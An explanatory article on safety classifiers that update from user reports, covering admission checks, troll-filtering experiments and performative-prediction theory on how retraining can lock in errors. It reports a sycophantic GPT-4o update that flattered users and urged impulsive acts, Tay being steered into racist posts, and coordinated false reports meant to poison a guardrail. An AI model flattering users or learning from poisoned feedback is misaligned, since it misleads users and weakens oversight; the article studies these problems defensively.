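# Safety classifiers that learn from user feedback: when checking the feedback locks in their errors

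## How safety classifiers learn from user reports

A safety classifier is a model that reads a piece of content, or an action that an AI agent is about to take, and labels it as allowed or not allowed. Social platforms run these models on posts and messages. AI companies run them on users' prompts and chatbots' answers, and engineers there often call them guardrails. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its own as "smaller, automated AI systems" that detect when someone asks its Fable 5 model for a restricted biology task, or when the model produces something harmful. Most guardrails do not change after release, according to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes one that does. An adaptive safety classifier, or adaptive guardrail, changes after deployment in response to feedback, much of it from users who think the classifier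 made a mistake.

### From message to decision

A school might run a filter over its pupils' chat with five categories: threat, profanity, sexual content, self-harm and harmless. (A category is either a kind of harm that the classifier is meant to distinguish or the harmless class.) The filter gives each message a score between 0 and 1 for every category, and developers usually read this score as the model's confidence. If the school sets a threshold of 0.8, the filter blocks a message with a threat score of 0.85 and delivers one with a threat score of 0.75.

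One evening a pupil writes to a friend before an online match, "you're dead tonight, bring your whole squad". The filter labels this a threat with 95% confidence and blocks it. Blocking harmless content is called a false alarm. The same week, pupils start saying "that's so room 12" about anyone who seems slow, referring to the classroom where some classmates get extra help with reading. The phrase contains no swear word or threat, so the filter labels it harmless and delivers it. Letting harmful content through is called a miss.

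Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and because real threats are rare, even a low error rate on harmless messages can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the filter reads 10,000 messages a day, ten of them real threats, and catches nine of the ten while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Staff then have to review about 109 flagged messages, about 100 of which are false alarms. Commercial classifiers can wrongly flag a much larger share of harmless messages. In *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, Slater (2025) found that Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 92.12% of 520 adversarial prompts but also flagged 43.08% of 520 benign ones.

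How to balance false alarms against missed misuse depends on the harm each causes. Anthropic accepted many false alarms in biology because it judged that misuse there could be catastrophic, and it limits the disruption by sending blocked requests to a less capable model. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms while it refines other classifiers against new threats. Thresholds can also apply to a customer's activity over time. OpenAI may limit access to its cybersecurity models once suspicious signals reach certain levels, and it warns developers that it will occasionally flag legitimate security research.

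Changing the threshold won't fix the banter error, though. A score of 95% doesn't guarantee that the model is right 95% of the time. If the training data held many real threats with the words "you're dead" and hardly any gaming talk, the model will give gaming talk high scores and be wrong nearly every time. A blind spot is a group of similar cases that a classifier consistently and confidently gets wrong, and one model can block too much in some blind spots and too little in others. Ming and colleagues measured this on the guardrail that the Chinese security company Sangfor put into production in March 2026. It caught only 42.58% of harmful requests about gambling, yet it blocked 66.87% of harmless requests phrased as role play. A stricter overall threshold would have blocked more of the gambling requests, but also more of the harmless role play. The model needed new examples or new rules,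 which people could add only after someone noticed the errors.

### Once round the loop

A user who thinks a classifier's decision is wrong reports it as a mistake and gives the label they think is right. An admission check then determines whether the report may influence the next version of the classifier. Reports that pass are used to update either the model itself or a memory of rules that the model consults. The operator then deploys the new version, and the process repeats with new reports on its decisions.

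Different people report false alarms and misses. The gamer knows that his message never arrived and has good reason to complain, but the room 12 joke is identified as a miss only if someone who saw it objects. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) make the same distinction for whole platforms in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, where successful appeals reveal wrongful removals and confirmed reports reveal misses. They write that because automated systems now decide nearly every eligible item, complaints carry information that the platform's own measurements may lack, although user feedback is "severely selective". OpenAI and Anthropic still ask for feedback, and both say it improves their systems. OpenAI points users who suspect a mistaken block to the thumbs-down button, where there is one, and Anthropic asks customers to contact its support team about wrongly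 blocked requests.

Reports need to be checked because a pupil who sends real threats can press the report button too, and so can ten of his friends. A filter that learned from every report would soon learn from theirs that threats are harmless. At Sangfor, a human team confirms each new failure before any retraining starts, which takes about two hours' work per round. Ming and colleagues could have automated this step but kept it manual because, they say, human confirmation makes the loop "hard to poison".

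### Updating weights and updating stored rules

An update can change the classifier's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as Sangfor's system does. Once the team has confirmed a failure and supplied at least 30 examples, language models write about 4,000 new conversations around it, half harmful and half harmless. Automatic steps then discard faulty conversations and keep those that the current guardrail misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, plus a share of the easy ones. The system trains a fresh model on this set and everything it kept from earlier rounds. It deploys the model only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any old one. The score is F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, calculated as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and *R* is recall (the share of harmful items that the model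 flags). A round takes 16 to 24 hours.

Other systems keep the model's weights fixed and change the cases or rules it consults. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that decides by precedent, using a library of 40,000 past cases, each with a label and its own similarity threshold. For each new post, the system retrieves the 16 most similar cases. Each case whose similarity to the post meets its threshold counts as one vote for its label, and the system applies the label with the most votes. If no case meets its threshold, the post goes to a human. Staff change the system's behaviour by relabelling a case, adding one or adjusting its threshold. *Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, 2026) uses written rules. A language model broadens a rule after a related miss and narrows it after a false alarm, and the system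 keeps the edit only if F1 on test conversations does not fall.

For the school, a weight update would mean retraining on a batch of gaming messages labelled harmless. A rule update might be a single line stating that talk of killing an opponent in a game is not a threat. The rule is easier to undo because anyone can read and delete it. A bad weight update affects the whole model, so the operator has to restore an earlier version. Ming and colleagues object that a truly new attack matches none of the accumulated rules and that stored cases don't generalize well to variants. They are defending their own design, but the objection is plausible. A report that fails the admission check changes neither the weights nor the rules.

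Both designs have become more common since 2025. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a guardrail that updates its weights when inputs look unfamiliar, and Sangfor has had a weight-updating guardrail in production since April 2026. Other systems update stored rules. Slater's framework writes new rules after an AI judge finds a failure. Ant Group's *SingGuard* (2026) reads its rules at run time, so operators can add some without retraining. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's guardrail, which refines lists of permitted and forbidden requests. *Lattice* uses a general-purpose guardrail to look for its own gaps. *CoPE* (2025) presents a content-labelling model and proposes that future versions learn from user appeals. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole loop from user report to redeployment and tests it in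 simulation.

### What a check compares a report with

Because the correct answer is rarely available, an admission check usually has to compare the report with something else, commonly the model's own prediction, the list of categories, the reporter's past record, or the number of other reports that agree.

Comparing a report with the model's prediction takes the least effort, since it needs no people and no waiting. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested a filter that discards user labels that disagree with a model's prediction. Every error report disagrees with the decision it complains about, so a strict filter using the deployed model would discard them all. A workable filter drops a report only where the model is confident, or uses a copy trained on other data. Either version is likely to discard the gamer's report as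 a prank, because he labels his message harmless and the model labels it a threat with 95% confidence.

The list of categories has the less obvious effect of limiting what users can report. A pupil who wants to report the room 12 joke opens a menu that offers threat, profanity, sexual content and self-harm, and none of them fits. If she picks "threat" to get the report through, a reviewer will find no threat and reject it. The list also limits the classifier's decisions. Under *SingGuard*, a risk that no active rule covers may pass as safe.

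Checking a reporter's record reasonably assumes that people who file false reports tend to do it again. But the record can mislead if it is based on how often the reporter agrees with the model. One filter in Ju and colleagues' study, for example, discards all of a user's data when too many of that user's labels disagree with the model. Under such a rule, the keenest gamer in the school, who truthfully reports ten blocked messages a week, would get the worst record. Basing the record on human rulings avoids this, provided that people have time to rule on enough of his reports.

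If a system counts agreeing reports without considering the model's prediction, enough users can overturn even a confident error. In *LiSA*, for instance, a broad rule takes effect only after about five reports support it without contradiction. Sangfor's system applies a similar count to unfamiliar traffic, and passes a cluster of conversations to human reviewers only once it has 30 members. Such thresholds make rare errors and errors affecting small groups harder to correct. A joke that circulates in two school classes may never reach the 30 needed for review, although thirty pupils with a grudge can file that many reports in an afternoon.

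Human reviewers can use any of these comparisons and can also read the message, but they are not fully independent of the classifier. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform's second review shares the policy, training and tooling of the system whose decisions it reviews, so both can misread a policy in the same way. Pal and colleagues also warn against treating agreement with the active policy as ground truth.

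### Correctable errors and lock-in

A check meant to stop trolls may also block the corrections that the classifier most needs.

A correctable error is one that the system would fix if it learned from the truthful reports available about it, whether or not the admission check lets those reports through. This excludes errors that nobody reports and errors that the system cannot learn to avoid even with good evidence. Between April and June 2026, Sangfor's system closed 14 of 15 new threats by itself. The remaining one was an attack in a language with little training data, and two rounds of retraining did not fix it. Ming and colleagues attribute this to the language models that write the training examples, which are weak in such languages. Changing the admission check would not have helped, because the attack had already passed human confirmation.

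Lock-in occurs when an error persists through every update even though truthful reports of it keep arriving. Suppose the school's check drops any report that contradicts a prediction made with more than 90% confidence. In the autumn, forty pupils report blocked gaming banter, and the check drops all forty reports. The January version therefore trains on no corrected gaming messages and again scores the banter at 95%, so the check drops the spring reports too. Reports about borderline messages, where the model's confidence is lower, still get through and improve the filter. Its average accuracy may rise from term to term while the banter stays blocked, and a head teacher who watches only the average will see the improvement but miss the error.

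Ming and colleagues' comparison of Sangfor's system with AdaptiveGuard includes a similar case, although the gate is an automatic detector rather than user reports. AdaptiveGuard updates only when its detector finds inputs that look unfamiliar. On two new kinds of misinformation, written as ordinary text, the detector did not fire and the guardrail never adapted. Its F1 stayed at 18.80 for false claims about territorial sovereignty and 70.05 for false claims that could lead to physical harm. Sangfor's system, where people had confirmed both gaps, reached 98.98 and 99.21 in the rounds devoted to them. Ming and colleagues were testing a competitor on data from their own customers, so the ranking deserves some suspicion. But AdaptiveGuard scored 93.59 on attacks rewritten in classical Chinese and 94.49 on attacks framed as role play, where its detector did fire, and that contrast within its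 own results is harder to dismiss.

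## Checking a report against the model's own prediction

In experiments, checking users' labels against a model's predictions has repaired most of the damage done by trolls, but it has also left some classifiers worse than they would have been without the check.

### Why operators check feedback

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from its conversations. Within 24 hours, pranksters had steered it into posting racist and sexist tweets, which led Microsoft to shut it down (Fortune, 2016). False reports can corrupt a safety classifier in much the same way.

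Honest feedback can do harm too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals rate the model's responses and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy down, and notes that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

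User feedback misled OpenAI again when it decided whether to launch the update. The company's own tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went with the users. It began a full rollback on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and it later promised to let testers' doubts block a launch even when user metrics look good. It is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy, because the update also changed the model's use of memory and fresher data. But the ratings could mislead even if users were honest, because they reflected what users liked rather than what was good for them. Similarly, a pupil who complains about a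 blocked message may only be saying that he wanted it delivered.

Meta had similar trouble with a signal more directly related to safety. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which chatbot answers would receive a heart emoji, and then trained chatbots to earn hearts. The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them in a live test, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. The heart predictor also gave low scores to answers that rightly refused a request, because users rarely give refusals a heart. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such data with a small safety classifier, but this brought only marginal improvement. They ended up keeping even the adversarial examples and relying on a separate safety reward, trained on experts' judgements, to counter them. Some users do reward plainly harmful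 output. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, show a logged conversation in which a user responds positively after getting a chatbot to break its safety rules.

Kim and colleagues measured how false reports affect a guardrail by randomly flipping some simulated user corrections. They passed the corrections to ReasoningBank, a method that turns failures into general guidance without waiting for more evidence. Its F1, on a scale of 0 to 1, was 0.936 with clean corrections, 0.882 with 10% flipped and 0.857 with 20% flipped. A guardrail that learned nothing scored 0.818, so even these unchecked reports were better than none. But random mistakes do less damage than targeted ones. Ten pupils who want to send threats will all file false reports about threats, which will weaken the filter there far more than the same number of false reports spread across everything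 it checks.

### Comparing each label with a prediction

Ju and colleagues at Meta AI tested this kind of check in 2022. Their experiment was early and used a small model, but few later experiments have tested honest users against malicious ones as systematically. In their benchmark, SafetyMix, simulated users label conversational messages as safe or unsafe. Crowdworkers had written the 30,000 messages for an earlier project, half as ordinary conversation and half as deliberately difficult cases, such as abuse without swear words. About 10% were unsafe.

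Each run used only 200 training messages, about ten per user, because Ju and colleagues wanted to make an otherwise simple task hard. Half the users were honest and half were trolls of a single type. The researchers then tested the resulting classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, using a measure that gives safe and unsafe messages equal weight, so that a classifier couldn't do well by calling everything safe. There were seven types of user:

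- Helpers label everything correctly.
- Ordinary trolls submit ordinary messages and give the wrong label 80% of the time.
- Master trolls do the same with difficult messages.
- Lazy trolls choose the label at random 80% of the time.
- Safe trolls call everything safe.
- Unsafe trolls call everything unsafe.
- Gaslight trolls submit only difficult unsafe messages and call them all safe.

To get a prediction for every message, Ju and colleagues split the training data into several parts and predicted the labels in each part with a model trained on all the others. Per-example removal drops every message where the user's label differs from the model's prediction. Flipping keeps the message but replaces the user's label with the model's. Per-user removal discards everything submitted by users whose labels differ from the model's more often than a set limit. A combined method discards everything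 from the users whose labels differ most often, then drops individual mismatches from everyone else. Ju and colleagues also tried soft bootstrapping, an older technique that keeps every message and trains on a blend of the user's label and the model's prediction.

Their most elaborate filter, Soft PURR (soft per-user robust removal), scores each labelled message *x* by

score(*x*) = *α f*(*x*) + (1 − *α*) *g*(*U*(*x*) \ *x*)

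and removes it if the score is too low. Here *f*(*x*) measures how well the label agrees with the model's prediction, *U*(*x*) \ *x* is everything else the same user submitted, and *g* is the average of *f* over those other messages. Agreement is *f*(*x*) = *yp* + (1 − *y*)(1 − *p*), where *y* is the user's label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) and *p* is the model's probability that the message is unsafe. The weight *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the message itself counts against the user's record. At *α* = 1 the record drops out and only the single message matters. (The paper's text gives *α* = 0 for this case, which contradicts its own formula.)

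With this score, a user's record can get a surprising report accepted only if the user mostly agrees with the model about other things. Suppose the school used the score on the gamer's report. He labels his banter safe, so *y* = 0, and the model gives it a 0.95 probability of being a threat, so *f* = 0.05. If his other labels agree well with the model and average 0.9, then with *α* = 0.5 his report scores 0.475 and passes a threshold of 0.4. But if his other reports are also about gaming, they average about 0.05 too, so his final score is about 0.05 and falls below the threshold.

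### What the filters repaired and what they damaged

The table gives the error rates that Ju and colleagues measured, averaged over ten runs (five for soft bootstrapping and Soft PURR). The "perfect removal" row shows the error rates a filter could achieve if it removed all the data from trolls and nothing else.

| Method | Helpers only | Ordinary trolls | Master trolls | Lazy trolls | Safe trolls | Unsafe trolls | Gaslight trolls |
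|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 29% | 16% | 21% | 22% | 21% |
| Per-example flipping | 6% | 23% | 20% | 11% | 18% | 17% | 29% |
| Per-example removal | 5% | 19% | 18% | 8% | 20% | 21% | 31% |
| Soft bootstrapping | 4% | 24% | 28% | 19% | 16% | 19% | 21% |
| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% | 23% | 13% | 20% | 21% | 38% |
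| Combined removal | 5% | 12% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 10% | 28% |
| Soft PURR | 4% | 15% | 14% | 9% | 17% | 21% | 30% |

The check works well against ordinary trolls. The classifier gets 31% of cases wrong without a filter and 12% with the combined method, which is not far from the 8% of perfect removal. The method succeeds because most labels are still right. Half the users give the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all labels are false. A model trained on such data mostly learns the true pattern and can then pick out labels that don't fit it. When Ju and colleagues raised the share of false labels to 50%, the unfiltered classifier did no better than chance.

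Looking at users as well as messages helped because trolls tend to give bad feedback repeatedly. Removing whole users was too blunt on its own, since even an ordinary troll labels one message in five correctly and a training set of 200 is too small to lose many correct labels. The combined method caught 83% of the troll examples. Nearly half of what it removed was not troll examples, but the classifier still did far better.

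Against gaslight trolls, no method did better than leaving the data unfiltered. Error rose from 21% without a filter to 31% with per-example removal and 38% with per-user removal. Ju and colleagues suggest this happened partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of these difficult messages. Each checking model therefore learned from the trolls that such messages are safe, and its predictions then matched the trolls' other labels.

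The overall share of honest users doesn't help here, because a model learns from the labels on similar messages. Half the users in this test were honest, but every label on the difficult unsafe messages was false. Where most labels are false, a filter that trusts the prevailing pattern will keep the false labels and treat users who contradict them as trolls. This can happen even without trolls. If most pupils honestly think "that's so room 12" is harmless, a filter trained on their labels will drop the report from the pupil who knows whom the phrase hurts.

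That explains why the filter didn't help, but not why it did harm. Per-example removal caught only 12% of the gaslight trolls' messages, and 71% of what it removed came from elsewhere. If the honest half of the data had the usual 10% of unsafe messages, it contained only about ten examples correctly marked unsafe, and losing even a few would hurt. But this account doesn't fit per-user removal, which on average caught 63% of the gaslight trolls' messages and removed nothing else, yet produced the highest error in the table. Ju and colleagues don't explain this, so the 38% deserves more caution than the 31%.

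When all users were honest, per-example removal raised error from 4% to 5%, and flipping and per-user removal each raised it to 6%. These differences are small, but a filter can only do harm when there are no false labels to find. An operator with few trolls would take on this extra error for little benefit. The average also understates the harm, because the filter removes true labels where the model is wrong, and those labels could have corrected it.

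### Judging the reporter

Facebook was scoring its users' trustworthiness before Ju and colleagues ran their tests. Morris (2018) reported in *Facebook Is Rating How Trustworthy You Are* that the company had begun using scores from zero to one as part of its work against false news. Tessa Lyons, the product manager in charge, said in an interview quoted by Boing Boing that if fact-checkers confirmed a user's report of a false article, the company might give that user's later reports more weight. She also said that "people often report things that they just disagree with."

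This score has an advantage over per-user removal in SafetyMix, because users earn trust when a fact-checker confirms their reports, whatever Facebook's models predicted. Someone who kept finding articles that the models had missed would gain influence. But fact-checkers can confirm only the reports they review, and Facebook used the score as one signal in choosing which stories to send them. A user who started with a low score could therefore have had more trouble raising it.

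European law requires a version of per-user removal. Under Article 23 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, online platforms must, after a warning, stop processing notices and complaints for a reasonable period from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. The effect on corrections depends on how a platform decides that a complaint is unfounded. If it relies on the classifier that made the original decision, the keen gamer in the school could have his complaints suspended because his correct ones were repeatedly marked as unfounded.

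Much of the later research on reliability concerns paid annotators, who can be compared directly because they label the same items. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability and the true answers together. Its method infers the likely answers from the conflicting labels, scores annotators against them, then repeats the process with more weight on the more reliable annotators. The method does not need an existing classifier to approve labels, but without answers from an outside source it still depends on patterns of agreement among people, and good annotators sometimes disagree with the rest.

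In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested how often such methods remove the wrong people. One dataset, DICES-350, holds safety ratings of 350 items by 123 people, 19 of whom its creators had identified as spammers. The other is a survey of 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers. Using each of three common measures of reliability, they removed the lowest-scoring annotators first. The best results came from removing fewer than 5%. With all three measures, removing more moved the average label away from the genuine annotators' average, often because it removed people who disagreed instead of spammers. Most spammers answered much like everyone else, and the few who stood out tended to repeat one answer, which on these tasks can look like agreement. These conditions are harder for a filter and more realistic than those in SafetyMix, where half the users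 are trolls with distinctive habits.

A method can do better if it allows for differences of opinion between groups. *NUTMEG* (2025) models disagreement between groups of annotators separately from spam. In simulations, it recovered most of the true labels for a minority that had a quarter as much data as the majority. Accuracy was still lower for the minority, and it fell by a further 4.22% on average as spam rose from none to 25%. A school could try this on the room 12 joke only if it knew which pupils got help with reading and enough of them filed reports, and it might have good reasons not to store who gets that help.

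A single trust score per user also assumes that people are equally reliable about everything. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, study evaluators who are truthful on some topics and misleading on others. They argue that where misleading evaluators outnumber honest ones, no method can find the truth from feedback alone. Suppose 30 pupils call a joke cruel and 70 call it harmless. Those reports could come from 30 honest pupils and 70 who are protecting the joke, or from 70 honest pupils and 30 with a grudge. The reports are identical, so counting or averaging them can't reveal which story is true. (The formal proof has a slip, since it fixes the misleading answers in a way that would let the two cases be told apart, but the argument from swapped roles holds without it.)

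In Ghasemi and Crowley's simulation, two of ten evaluators were honest, three lied on some topics and five approved of everything. Taking the median opinion, a standard defence against a few extreme liars, did worse than averaging. A learner that estimated each evaluator's reliability on each topic recovered the truth, but it needed occasional access to correct answers.

### Which model does the checking

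In SafetyMix, the checking models learn from the same pool of labels that they check. In a second experiment, Ju and colleagues instead used an existing safety classifier to score 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. They also had three crowdworkers judge whether each message was a good response. Soft PURR, which also used the average score of the sender's other messages, identified the bad messages better than each message's score alone.

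Ju and colleagues treat this as support for their first result, and it suggests that people who send one bad message to a chatbot tend to send more. But the users had given no labels, so the experiment couldn't show whether an existing classifier can distinguish false reports from true ones.

The choice of checking model affects which errors users can correct. If forty pupils report gaming banter as harmless and hardly anyone calls it a threat, models trained on part of the pool of reports can learn from those and accept the rest. They may need many reports to do so, since Ju and colleagues' models started from a pretrained classifier, which may carry over its old errors. A fixed classifier that is confidently wrong about banter will reject all forty reports. Where it is right, however, it will also reject false reports from forty pupils with a grudge, whereas pooled checking is vulnerable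 when most reporters are wrong.

A stronger model might be a better judge of reports. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested a related idea on chatbot answers. They planted errors in 2,000 answers to hard questions, for instance by swapping a name or reversing a condition. Two models then revised each answer, once with a simulated user comment explaining how to fix the error and once without. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with the comment and 86.3% without it. The smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with the comment and 42.7% without it.

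Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the two revisions without seeing the comment. They looked at the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, so only one choice was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly in 80.9% of these cases for Qwen's revisions but only 54.6% for Gemini 3 Flash's. The errors that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't fix alone seem to have been hard for Gemini 3.1 Pro to notice as well. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it was right 87.7% of the time on errors it could fix alone and 72.2% of the time on errors it had needed the comment to fix.

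With comments from real conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the corrected answer in only 54% of such cases for Qwen and 34% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures are less reliable than those for the planted errors. A model decided which revisions counted as corrected, and its decisions matched human ones only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

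None of this involved safety reports, but it suggests that a checking model with the same gaps as the classifier will tend to reject the reports that would fill them. A stronger checker helps more when the error is easy for it to recognize than when the case is hard for both models. On planted errors, where the model had information about the error and how to fix it, kappa was high and its verdicts were usually sound. So a checker that reads the gamer's explanation ("we were about to play a match") might do better than one that only compares his label with its own.

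Disagreement can also be a reason to look more closely. When Pal and colleagues label real traffic to test Uber's guardrail, they use a stronger model to judge each interaction without being shown the guardrail's decision. Where the two disagree, a separate adjudication settles the label. A sample of the cases where they agree also goes to adjudication, which gives the company some chance of finding errors that both models share. The team limits how many examples come from any one source so that no single user dominates the sample.

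Sangfor's system does the opposite of an agreement filter by favouring training examples that the deployed guardrail gets wrong. Ming and colleagues found that a guardrail tends to err in one direction on an unfamiliar threat, either blocking too much or letting too much through. They also found that reversing the preference for its mistakes made the retrained guardrail worse. The system can learn from disagreement because it doesn't use the deployed guardrail to decide which label is right.

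Ju and colleagues filtered and retrained only once, so they left open whether further rounds would compound the model's errors or correct them. The outcome depends largely on whether the checking model can change. If each version of a classifier accepts only labels it already agrees with, and the next version learns only from those labels, retraining can leave any version unchanged, including one that is wrong.

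## How retraining can settle on a wrong model

A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged. The idea comes from the study of performative prediction, in which using a predictor changes the data later used to judge and retrain it. In *Performative Prediction* (2021), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining reaches a stable point and how good the resulting model is. Their results are reassuring under certain conditions, but a filter that keeps only agreeing reports violates them.

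### Models that change their own data

Perdomo and colleagues begin with a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. The bank charges borrowers it predicts are risky more interest, which makes them more likely to default, so next year's records depend partly on this year's model. A safety classifier also affects the records it learns from, because it determines which messages arrive and therefore which misses people can notice. If it also helps to check reports, it influences which reports count.

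The theory describes a model by its parameters *θ*, such as a classifier's weights. A data point *z* might be a message and its label, and the loss ℓ(*z*; *θ*) is the penalty for the model's prediction on that point. The distribution map *D*(*θ*) gives the distribution of data that results from deploying the model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same whichever model is in use. For the school, *θ* would be this term's filter, and *D*(*θ*) would be the distribution of labelled messages available for training at the end of term.

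The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)], where *z* comes from *D*(*θ*).

An operator who retrains has data only from the model that was running. If *θ*ₜ is the model deployed in round *t*, retraining chooses

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* that minimizes E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)], where *z* comes from *D*(*θ*ₜ).

A model is a stable point if it is already the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the data it would itself produce. Stability is therefore much easier to verify, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. The operator can retrain once and see whether the model changes, whereas verifying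 optimality requires knowing what would have happened under every other model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature *X* is either +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + *θX*, and the true probability is ½ + *μX* + *εθX*, where *μ* is the coin's own bias and *ε* is the strength of the forecast's effect on the toss. With *μ* = 0.1 and *ε* = 0.2, retraining replaces *θ* with 0.1 + 0.2*θ*. A model that starts at 0 moves to 0.1, then 0.12, then 0.124, and approaches the stable point *μ*/(1 − *ε*) = 0.125. At that point, the model forecasts a 62.5% probability of heads when *X* = +1, and heads come up 62.5% of the time.

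The optimal point is *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*), or about 0.167. That model forecasts a 66.7% chance of heads, but heads come up only 63.3% of the time. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.2333 against 0.2344), because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. "Optimal" here means only that the model has the lowest performative risk. A model can lower that risk by making the world more predictable, which may or may not be good for the people in it.

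### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable point if the feedback is weak enough compared with the shape of the loss. The theorem uses three quantities:

- The sensitivity *ε* limits how far the data move when the model changes. For any two models, the distance between *D*(*θ*) and *D*(*θ*′) is at most *ε* times the distance between *θ* and *θ*′. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance one would have to shift the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
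- The strong convexity *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. A large *γ* means that one model fits clearly best.
- The smoothness *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss, taken with respect to *θ*, changes when the data or the parameters change.

If two different starting models are each retrained once, the distance between them is multiplied by at most *εβ*/*γ*. The data shift by up to *ε* per unit of difference between the models, and the slope of the loss changes by up to *β* per unit of shift in the data. Dividing that change in slope by the loss's curvature *γ* gives the largest possible shift in the minimum. If *ε* < *γ*/*β*, the factor is below 1 and every round brings the two models closer. After *t* rounds, a model's distance to the stable point is at most (*εβ*/*γ*)ᵗ times its original distance. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds reduce that distance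 about a thousandfold.

Under the theorem's conditions, retraining gradually removes the starting model's influence. If those conditions held for the school, its filter would end up the same whether or not it began with a blind spot for gaming banter.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that every stable point lies within 2*L*_z*ε*/*γ* of every optimal point, where *L*_z is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the data. When feedback is weak, *ε* is small, so retraining ends close to the best available model.

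If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge. Suppose a model predicts a single number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists. A navigation app can behave similarly if it sends every driver down the emptier of two roads. That road fills up, the app records slow traffic there, and the next day it sends everyone down the other road.

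It is unclear how often real systems meet these conditions. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the assumed limits on a model's influence "patently false in practice". Doctors, for example, often treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a cutoff, so a tiny change in the prediction can decide whether someone gets treatment. There is little direct evidence either way. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that deployed a range of models and recorded the data each one produced. Most experiments combine a real dataset with simulated reactions. Perdomo and colleagues, for example, used real credit records and simulated how applicants would adjust their finances.

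### What stability leaves open

Even when retraining converges, it can settle on the worst possible model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, compare a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, whose ideas seem right because everyone nearby repeats them. They prove that a stable model can be the worst one with a simple case in which the data *z* always equal *εθ* and the loss is −*βθz* + (*γ*/2)*θ*².

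When *β* = *γ* = 1, *ε* = 0.75 and *θ* ranges from −1 to 1, the convergence theorem applies because *ε* is below *γ*/*β*. Each round multiplies *θ* by 0.75, so the model approaches the stable point at 0. But the performative risk is −0.25*θ*², which is highest at 0 and lowest at −1 and 1, so every round of retraining makes the model worse. The bound on the distance between stable and optimal points still holds, but it is useless here because it allows a distance of 1.5, and no model is more than 1 away from the stable point.

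A stable model can also look excellent when its forecasts are useless. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes stability as a property that the model's own data cannot refute. In the paper's example, an event happens one percentage point more often than forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one percentage point less often if the forecast is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is right on average and can pass a very wide range of statistical checks. But these forecasts don't help predict what will happen, and their average squared error is about 0.25, the worst achievable. A forecaster who always said 0% would have an error of only 0.01, because the forecast itself would make the event rare. Someone who had data only from the forecasts around 50% would have no reason to try this.

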